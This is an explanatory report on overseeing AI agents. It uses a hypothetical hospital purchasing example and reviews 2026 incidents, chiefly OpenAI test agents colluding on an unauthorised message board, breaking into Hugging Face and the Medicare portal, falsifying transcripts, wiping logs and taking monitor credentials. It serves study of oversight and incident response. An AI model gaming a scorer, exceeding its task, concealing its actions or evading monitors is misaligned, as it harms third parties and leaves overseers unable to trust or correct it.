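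An order from an unapproved supplier is likewise a violation, even if the gloves are fine. The board approves suppliers in advance because most bad suppliers usually deliver acceptable goods. If one in 50 deliveries from unvetted suppliers were faulty, about seven of the hospital's 365 violations a year would result in faulty gloves. A board that judged orders by their results would accept the other 358 and learn about the problem only when a glove tore during an operation.

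The result still matters for deciding what to do, since the hospital needn't return good gloves in an emergency, but it doesn't affect whether the agent broke the rule. The clerk could therefore judge that from the order, the confirmation and the supplier list, and record her verdict before she opens the delivery report.

### Which remedies help

Putting exceptions first has reasonable support. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants readily identified an error when it made the checks fail and a comment explained the problem. This suggests that people can deal with a problem once somebody has pointed it out, but the study didn't test the order of items in a board report.

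The evidence on linking each claim to the record is mixed. For their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, linked each one to the relevant passage or screenshot, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. They compared it with the ordinary display. The counts in this table are calculated from their published averages.

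| | Ordinary display | Display with checklist and links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77% entirely because participants no longer rejected two correct answers. They recognised no more errors than before, and became more confident about the ones they missed.

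The green check marks may be partly to blame. They repeated the agent's own account, so requirements it wrongly claimed to have met also got a check mark. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports ten experiments in which people judged whether AI-written sentences were true. Showing them an AI's verdicts and confidence scores led them to over-rely on it, but showing only search results and excerpts of evidence did not. The hospital's report should therefore show the shipping company's name next to the approved list so the reader can compare them, without a "supplier approved" check mark.

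That result also counts against stating uncertainty as a percentage. A confidence score seems more useful for deciding which cases a person should look at. In the same experiments, combining AI and human ratings according to the AI's confidence was more accurate than using either alone. People still need to be careful with the cases they are given. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants judged items on which the AI had low confidence. One form of AI help raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the AI was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. The report can express uncertainty better by saying what is missing. One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find.

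How much the right to ask follow-up questions helps depends on the questions people ask. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Before deciding whether to accept the draft, some had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would change if a step were different, some both and some neither. Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Combining both kinds brought no further benefit.

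A board member who asks "Was everything in order?" is doing what the programmers did when they told the agent to check its code. If she instead asks "What did the check count as an approved supplier?", she is asking about an assumption, and the answer would show that the check counted the marketplace as one. She should ask for the record along with the answer, because an agent's explanation of its own conduct may be wrong.

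The hospital could also have two models write opposing reports and let a lay judge decide. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had models argue for different answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, and 60% without any help. Michael and colleagues made a fairer comparison in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), using human debaters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after hearing a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

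These results are encouraging, though each question had one right answer and a text that could be quoted. A judge's own opinion can also keep them from accepting correct advice. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time when one AI confirmed their wrong answer.

For the glove order, one model would argue that it broke the supplier rule and the other that it didn't. This has an advantage over asking two models for their verdicts, because even if both would treat every seller on the marketplace as approved, one of them has to look for evidence that this seller isn't, and the seller's name is in the confirmation. The hospital could hold a debate for each of the six orders that reach the clerk, though it can't hold 10,000 debates a day.

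### Two reports on the same day

Both of these invented reports describe the same 10,000 orders. The first is poor.

> **Purchasing report, Tuesday**
>
> Our purchasing agents had another strong day. They placed 10,000 orders across the group, at prices 1% below last month's average. They followed a rigorous procedure for every order, checking stock, comparing offers, confirming the supplier's status and verifying the result.
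>
> More than 99.9% of orders complied fully with the board's rules. Automated review flagged a small number of orders for further attention, and staff are handling them.
>
> When North Hospital ran low on surgical gloves, an agent responded within minutes and secured 200 boxes at only 4.10 euros each through our approved marketplace. The gloves arrived the same afternoon.
>
> Overall confidence in the day's purchasing is 98%.

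The second is good.

> **Purchasing report, Tuesday: one violation, seven unresolved items**
>
> **Violation.** At 10:42, agent 14 ordered 200 boxes of gloves for North Hospital through the marketplace, for 820 euros. The marketplace is on the approved list, but the company that shipped the gloves is not. *Links: order, confirmation, approved list.* The ward has received the gloves but has not opened them. The head of supplies will reply by Friday.
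>
> **Unresolved.** Suppliers sent three invoices that match no order in the log. Four transcripts are missing, so nobody has checked those orders for patient data. *Links: invoices, order numbers.*
>
> **What we checked.** The detector read 9,996 transcripts and flagged 101. A second model cleared 95 of the flagged transcripts, and no person has read those 95. A clerk read the other six and dismissed five. In last month's test, the two models together found 90 of 100 planted violations.
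>
> **Assumption.** We used the supplier list of 1 June.
>
> **Trend.** The marketplace handled 12% of orders, up from 9% last month. Prices fell by 1%.
>
> **Decision for the board.** Should agents stop using the marketplace until it names the seller before each order?

The poor report could pass a fact-check on almost every line. It presents the violation as a success, which makes outcome bias more likely, and a reader would have no reason to ask who shipped the gloves. It also doesn't explain what the 98% means. The good report gives the board a decision it can make without knowing anything about AI, and enough information to doubt the rest of the report. Its figure of 90 in 100 is a test result, so the board can ask which kinds of violation the test included.

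Board members may still prefer the first format. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, although the questions about assumptions worked better. The hospital therefore shouldn't choose a format by its board's preference. It could put the same five invented violations into both formats, give each to a few managers from other departments, and count how many violations they find with each.

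## What does it take to reconstruct a serious incident?

The hospital's clerk can work out what happened with the glove order in minutes, because one agent placed it and three documents describe it. An incident with hundreds of agents, several companies and partly unreliable records is much harder to reconstruct. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines one such incident, in which agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

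From 7 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible, and agents with impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but these agents noticed each other's activity in a software store they all used, and on 8 July one of them set up a message board there. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on it.

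The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags, but they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents searched for earlier ExploitGym data at Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and the next afternoon another ran its own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

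### Seven questions

On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on what the inquiry would cover:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them internally or only test them?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, in order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they did?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
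7. Did ExploitGym itself contribute to the misbehaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had already published as a guide to such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. It is a reasonable question, though the answer could shift some of the blame from the models to the test.

Three topics from METR's guide are missing: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour. These topics would help most in predicting the next incident. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

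OpenAI also set the period that Wijk and colleagues could investigate, which ran from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that they compromised more of its systems after 13 July, but Wijk and colleagues could not investigate the earlier activity or the later compromises.

### Six days and two collections of records

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, and took part under contract to METR. They accepted no payment from OpenAI, but accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they requested data and questioned nine of its researchers.

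The first collection was a copy of the message board. It came from a part of the software store with about 20 million entries. Of these, 1.2 million began with the two letters the agents used to mark their messages. Most were fragments of files, because the agents had to cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Once reassembled, the marked entries came to about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. With an OpenAI researcher's help, the investigators also checked the remaining 18.8 million entries, which didn't look like intentional communication.

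The transcripts were more difficult. OpenAI first provided about 80 and then another 200 or so, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way help an investigator find the main events but can't show how common anything was, or what is missing. During the second visit, the investigators therefore took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI later traced six of the 15. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them.

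After four days at OpenAI, the investigators had therefore seen only a minority of the agents' activity in the attack. They had been willing to publish with this limitation stated in the report, and OpenAI had at first preferred that because collecting more data would take time. After the test measured the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for the board's address, which brought the total to about 1,300.

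The larger set also changed the findings. The investigators didn't learn until the third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. Every case they found was small and obvious, but they can't rule out subtler ones.

### Tracing 100 messages

The investigators then repeated the test on the larger set. They drew 100 messages at random from those posted between 7 and 13 July, leaving out file fragments, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one.

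| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but its transcript ends before the time of the message | 3 |
| Found the agent, but a system reset had wiped that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found the agent that probably wrote a script that sent the message | 1 |
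| Found no agent | 1 |

The rows add up to 101. The table has seven messages in the four middle rows but the text gives six, so the table presumably counts one message twice. This makes little difference to the result. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts capture a bit over 90% of it.

The test works because the board and the transcripts are separate records, like the hospital's log and its suppliers' invoices. An agent whose transcript is missing will still have left messages on the board. If the investigators had started from the transcripts and looked for matching messages, they could not have found a missing transcript.

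A sample of 100 is large enough to show that the set is mostly complete. If 93 out of 100 messages can be traced, the true share is probably between 86% and 97%, which means the transcripts don't show the writing of roughly 1,900 to 8,800 of the 63,000 messages. The claim about the agents is slightly stronger than the sample can support on its own, because 99 out of 100 is still compatible with a true share just under 95%. A second estimate supports the 90% figure. Using a different method, the investigators estimated that resets had wiped 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after the agents found the board, which is in line with the two cases in the table.

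The sample says very little about anything rare. If a share q of all messages has some property, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is

(1 − q)^100

If one message in a thousand is missing, the chance that a random check of 100 messages finds none of the missing ones is 0.999^100, or about 90%. One in a thousand would be 63 messages, slightly more than the average agent posted. The test would therefore usually fail to detect that one agent's entire transcript was missing, even if that agent had done something worse than all the others.

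It also can't detect communication that never reached the board. The agents exchanged some messages elsewhere in the software store, and some through outside services, including datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the board contained at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within the store. Wijk and colleagues found this estimate consistent with what they saw but didn't investigate it carefully.

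The gaps may not be random, because some agents tried to trigger resets to wipe recent activity from their transcripts. The investigators found no sign that this had worked by 13 July, and the agents' long history of failed attempts makes that finding fairly convincing. Still, the 7% gap is more worrying because agents were trying to create gaps.

### Working out when things happened

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run, but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover the timestamps within the available time and computing budget. Without them, the investigators couldn't tell which of two agents had made a discovery first, or compare the agents' actions with events at Hugging Face.

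They looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date or by receiving a web page with a fresh time on it. (The agents could often do the latter only because they had gained internet access they weren't supposed to have.) The investigators then estimated the times in between, assuming that every step took equally long. If step a happened at time t_a and step b at time t_b, then step k, somewhere between them, happened at

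t_k = t_a + (t_b − t_a) × (k − a) / (b − a)

An agent that saw 14:00 at step 200 and 14:30 at step 300 would thus have reached step 250 at about 14:15.

They checked the method by hiding a known time, estimating it from its neighbours and comparing the two. Across about 139,000 such tests, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes. Almost 280 were off by more than five minutes, the worst by about nine hours. The test also makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to cluster and a time is easy to estimate when the next known one is close.

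As a further check, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times the investigators had read directly from transcripts were correct to within a few seconds, and the ten they had estimated were correct to within a few minutes. Errors that small don't affect the main sequence of events. On 11 July, for example, about 11 hours passed between when one agent first read files on a Hugging Face server and when another ran code there. But estimates near the start or end of a transcript can be hours out, so claims about which agent did something first are much less certain there.

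### Letting one of the models read the evidence

Many transcripts were several million tokens long. If they averaged three million, the whole set would contain about three billion words, which would take a person reading day and night around 23 years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

The investigators ran 12 searches over the whole set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. In each search, the model went through every transcript in sections, listed relevant entries, explained what was happening and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote a report. The investigators read selected passages themselves, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and for some searches the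 investigators didn't have time to read much of it.

The model made serious mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice the error for some time. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. The first search for deception missed the falsified transcripts, and a later search designed to find them still missed at least one that the investigators knew about.

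The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whatever agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a routine test. The model's analysis didn't make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have made the behaviour sound too worrying because the attacker had approval from the message board, although that approval came from other agents on the same board.

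Wijk and colleagues worry that the summaries present the agents' motives too charitably or make their teamwork look more impressive than it was. Such a bias is a bigger problem than random error because it pushes the findings in one direction.

The investigators also had no assurance that the reviewing model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was honest. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of the same model, so it was partly reading about itself. Those copies had cooperated with other agents in activity they knew was unwanted, and the investigators thought that reading about this might make the reviewing model more inclined to do the same. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

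They think a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody could have read the material in six days without AI, so the realistic alternative was to read a few dozen transcripts carefully. Doing so would probably have given a better account of those agents and a much worse one of how 1,200 agents worked together.

### OpenAI's control over the report

Under the agreement, the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other information that wasn't already public. OpenAI limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained and used the main model, how large the agents' budgets were, and how the resets worked.

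The investigators state at the start of the published report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but the investigators would have had to leave the statement out if OpenAI had cut something essential. If the statement is right, the redactions did less damage than those in METR's October assessment of Anthropic.

OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They disclose that they knew a report could discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this influenced their judgment calls during drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. Their disclosure is unusually frank, and their concern is understandable as long as such access depends on the company's goodwill rather than on a legal right. The pressure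 probably affected the wording more than the facts, but a harsher description might have been equally accurate.

The investigators also couldn't run the main model. About 95% of the agents in the attack were instances of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent and never intended for release. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented the kind of rerun Ezell and colleagues recommend after severe incidents. The investigators couldn't, for example, give the model a solvable task to see whether it would still try to cheat.

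### What Hugging Face's records add

When Hugging Face began investigating the attack on its systems, it could learn from its logs what the attacker had done, but not who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous system of AI agents but says the company did not know which model they ran on. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

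Hugging Face also used AI to read its logs. It first tried commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that anyone can download and run on their own computers, and says the work took hours instead of the usual days. The investigators at OpenAI ran into similar filters, but OpenAI could turn them off. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a suitable model tested and ready before an incident. This might have helped the investigators at OpenAI too, since they could have used an open model on OpenAI's computers to have a sample of the transcripts read by a model that played no part in the attack, without sending the data outside the company.

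On 27 July, Hugging Face published a full reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) quotes its summary at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. The reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, grouped into about 6,280 clusters. Some of the evidence came from Hugging Face's own systems. The rest came from a computer outside both companies that the agents had taken over and used as a base, from which Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs while expelling them. Hugging Face then matched the two sets of records and decoded most of the commands that the agents had encrypted.

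These records are the better evidence of harm. Hugging Face found that the agents had read some operational records of search queries and five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or a similar test. It found no effect on other customers' models or datasets. The inquiry at OpenAI didn't examine the extent of the breach, and relied on the two companies for some technical details. OpenAI also had no power to redact Hugging Face's logs.

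The records from both sides largely agree on timing. The number of messages on the board peaked on 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that 7,677 of the actions Hugging Face reconstructed took place that day, more than on any other. A third source, SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, allows a more precise comparison. It describes two public repositories where the agents stored files during the attack. Outside monitoring had listed 544 items there and retrieved 510 of them. The last upload was at 01:38 UTC on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues estimated from OpenAI's transcripts that a large share of the agents had stopped running at around 01:30 that night. Such a close match with an outside record would be unlikely if the reconstructed times were badly wrong.

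The accounts differ on how many agents took part and what they wanted. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", but the transcripts show about 700. The company inferred that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal solutions to the test, but the investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and an interest in solutions or other agents' transcripts in 89. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%.

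Most of the agents had both motives, and the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. The five datasets fit either motive, so Hugging Face's logs can't settle the question. The agents' reasoning is better evidence, but the investigators didn't have time to closely check how the model classified it.

Early accounts also needed correcting. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that Hugging Face had quietly revised its post to make clear that the agents had not broken into Modal, the cloud company hosting the computer they used as a base. A Modal customer had left that computer open to the public.

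OpenAI also published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which states that the security company CrowdStrike helped validate its key findings and that the METR and Redwood assessment informed its analysis. Agreement between OpenAI's account and the investigators' is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between either account and Hugging Face's logs.

### What the inquiry established and what it could not

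The inquiry left little doubt that the agents had broken their instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified weakness. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task. One acknowledged that the attack was, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. The evidence of collaboration is equally strong, because the messages survive and the investigators traced nearly all of those they sampled to an agent.

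The inquiry's negative findings are less certain. A model's search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. Agents often reasoned about evading automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. It seems safe to say that alerting humans was rare, since the model had no obvious reason to overlook behaviour that would reflect well on the agents. The finding about hiding from people is weaker because it depends on the agents having written such thoughts down, and on the same model, which had already described one deceptive act too favourably.

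The investigators couldn't establish why so many agents stopped at once on 12 July, although they suspect an outside process ended the runs. They therefore don't know whether those agents would have achieved their goals.

They also could not explain why the agents followed one another so readily. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated messages on the board as legitimate instructions. If so, the same training could cause trouble in agents unrelated to hacking, such as purchasing agents that take requests from other agents. The agreed questions did not cover how OpenAI had trained the model.

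## How long does it take to find out, and what does the delay cost?

OpenAI's agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July 2026, and OpenAI took nine days to realise that the attackers were its own agents. That was fairly quick. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal in June, the agency that runs the portal did not hear about it until September.

Delays like these have several parts with different causes, so it helps to separate five dates: when the agent acted (action), when somebody noticed something was wrong (detection), when somebody established which agent did it and who was running it (attribution), when the people affected heard about it (notice), and when the public did (publication). Suppose one of the hospital's agents sends a patient's diagnosis to a supplier on 1 March. A clerk finds the message on 20 March and identifies the agent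 from the log that afternoon. The patient gets a letter on 15 April. A better detector could have saved up to 19 days, but the hospital could shorten the other 26 only by deciding faster whom to tell.

| Case (2026) | Action | Detection | Attribution | Notice | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face: by 13 July; OpenAI: 19 July | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 16 July; OpenAI: 21 July |
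| OpenAI's agent at the Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 30 July |
| Test of Google's Gemini | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |
| Test at the UK AI Security Institute | July | Within an hour, reportedly | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's later incident in New South Wales | Around the end of September | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | Within 48 hours | By 6 October |

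An outsider would need the unknown dates to judge Anthropic's and Google's conduct. An incident in May that Google confirmed in September may have gone unnoticed for four months, or somebody may have noticed it the same day.

The dates also don't always come in the same order. Hugging Face published its account four days before anyone knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI's detection date in that case is debatable, because some of its staff had seen warning signs long before 19 July.

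### Warnings that did not reach the right people

OpenAI's technical report describes three warnings before the break-in. On 26 May, agents in training exploited a flaw in the company's internal software store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and saw agents going online without permission.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert because something was systematically probing the research network for open connections. Responders traced the probing to agents working on ExploitGym, the hacking test, and saw that the agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

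On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the store and taken it down, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. The responders took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weak points and reported the flaw to the store's developer. But the leaders in charge of detecting incidents still didn't realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July. Early the next day, less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents were on the public internet again.

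The responders in July seem to have done competent security work. They repaired the store, but the agents kept looking for ways out when a task was impossible, and they found another.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, saying that the company "knew" in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, which fits the evidence better. One team had seen something in May, but that doesn't mean the company's leaders knew about it and decided to carry on. If the team's observation counts as detection, though, OpenAI detected the problem 46 days before the break-in.

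Warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight, and a company that runs thousands of tests presumably gets many alerts about odd network traffic, most of which may be harmless. This partly excuses the decision on 27 June, but it is a weaker excuse for 5 July, when responders had proof that agents had taken over a server.

The delay made the problem worse in ways that are unusual outside AI. The agents that devised a new message board on 8 July came from a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board and the route to the internet were available. According to Willison, the model's training began on 11 June, more than two weeks after the first warning. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings when the proper tools failed, so each week without detection could strengthen that habit. On 19 July, a different internal model found material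 for forging credentials that earlier agents had left in the store, and used it to make itself an administrator. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company, including credentials for the tool that monitored them.

OpenAI's monitors should now notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't conclusively show within another 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts was a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Under this rule, the June test, which continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous, would stop unless somebody showed that it was safe. This rule is probably the most useful of OpenAI's changes, but staff will be tempted to drop it if most alarms turn out to be false.

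OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the company improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new kind. An extra day's warning would also have achieved little on its own, since the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in and did not prevent it.

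### Eighty-four days at the Medicare portal

In June, OpenAI gave an experimental model research questions to answer from published statistics. One was about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model couldn't get the data from a national health institute, so it tried a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. When the portal rejected some of its requests, the model found a way to make the server run commands.

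The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* dates the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's e-mail to the government to 10 September, 84 days later. (It is 83 days if both dates are in Canberra time, where the breach happened early on 19 June.) Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on government e-mails and text messages, makes it possible to divide up that time:

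- For up to 55 days, until 12 August at the latest, nobody had noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review billions of earlier runs.
- For at least another 29 days, OpenAI knew and the government didn't.
- The e-mail went to an address for tips from the public, at 2:42 in the morning. Staff saw it about 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox.
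- They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

The public learned of the breach on 24 September in Australia, when the prime minister announced it (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. He said it has since concluded that it is better to give notice "even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports his explanation that OpenAI chose the address it did because staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their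 technical counterparts.

Despite the delay, the account was incomplete. The e-mail of 10 September said that OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this eight days later. But OpenAI's later statement, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes the statement at length. An earlier notice would also have contained mistakes, but the agency could have closed the portal sooner. Whoever receives a first notice should treat it as provisional and ask for a corrected one by a fixed date.

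The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's medical records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The greater harm was the risk that somebody else would use the same weakness, because the portal stayed online for at least 34 days after OpenAI had recorded the breach. Late notice also makes an investigation harder. If Services Australia had kept its server logs for only 30 days, the records of the breach would have been deleted nearly eight weeks before the e-mail arrived.

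OpenAI was only partly responsible for the last stage of the delay. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The government had reason to ask, since a public announcement can attract attackers while staff are still looking for other weak points. It also had an interest in preparing its own announcement.

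Where no outside organisation is involved, the company alone decides when to publish. In mid-September OpenAI disclosed six further cases of unwanted behaviour by its models. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the discovery dates, which include 25 May, 9 July and 9 August, so the oldest of these had waited almost four months. OpenAI said it often held reports back until it had several to publish together, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. It now aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a closer look within 12, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports. Complicated cases, especially those involving third parties, go through a slower process. That makes sense for publication, but third parties need the fastest notice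 of all, so notice and publication need separate deadlines.

### What made the fast cases fast

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had the records it needed from June onwards, but nobody had searched them. The same was probably true at Anthropic. Its head of safeguards told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts after the Hugging Face attack and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites.

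The UK AI Security Institute reportedly contained the incident in its July test within an hour. Somebody or something must have noticed it while the run was still going, and somebody must have had the authority to stop the run. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff also noticed an incident during a run and apparently had the authority to stop the run, but they judged that stopping was unnecessary.

The New South Wales case suggests that one company can get much faster. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in training in real time, and that an alarm goes off if they use the internet in ways they shouldn't. He said this was why the company could tell the state government about another hack within 48 hours. This is one case, described by an executive who had come to apologise, but the explanation is plausible. An alarm at the time of the action removes the 55-day delay, and a rule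 to give notice before the facts are complete removes most of the 29-day delay.

Searching old records is also expensive. OpenAI says it is spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models go through about 50 petabytes of data, using around 7,000 dedicated processors. The review goes back to November 2025 and has led the company to notify more than 100 organisations, but much of the information would have been more useful months ago.

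### How long sampling takes

The hospital's clerk can read about 100 orders a day, or 1% of the total. If she picks them at random, and spots 80% of the violations she reads, the average wait for her first discovery is

wait in days = 1 / (v × c × d)

where v is the number of violations per day, c is the chance that a given violation is among the orders she reads, and d is the chance that she spots it. With one violation a day, this is 1 / (1 × 0.01 × 0.8) = 125 days. By then the agents will have committed about 125 violations, and she will have found one.

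The time to find a violation varies widely around the average. She has an even chance of finding one within 87 days, but in one case out of ten she will have found nothing after 286 days. With 90 violations in 90 days, the probability that she finds none is 0.992^90, or about 49%, so a board that meets every three months should not be reassured by a clean report.

Hiring more readers shortens the delay only in proportion to their number. Ten clerks who read 10% of the orders would bring the average delay down to 12.5 days. Random reading at this scale is close to useless for rare violations. If a violation happens once a month, one clerk needs more than ten years on average to find the first.

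She can do much better by choosing what to read. About 12% of the hospital's orders, or 1,200 a day, go through the marketplace. The table shows the average wait if all the violations happen there, and if they all happen somewhere else.

| How the clerk picks her 100 orders | Violations all at the marketplace | Violations all elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all orders | 125 days | 125 days |
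| Only from marketplace orders | 15 days | Never |
| 80 from the marketplace, 20 from the rest | 19 days | 550 days |

Reading only marketplace orders is the best choice if the suspicion is right, but if it is wrong she will never find out. With the mixed sample, she waits four days longer if the suspicion is right but still has a small chance of finding out if it is wrong. A hospital that is less sure of its suspicion should put more of her time into the other orders.

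The hospital's detector, which catches 95% of violations, shortens the wait further. If the clerk reads the 100 or so orders it flags each day, the average wait is 1 / (0.95 × 0.8), or 1.3 days. But that holds only for the kinds of violation the detector recognises. She would never find the other kinds by reading only flagged orders, which is a good reason to keep reading some orders at random.

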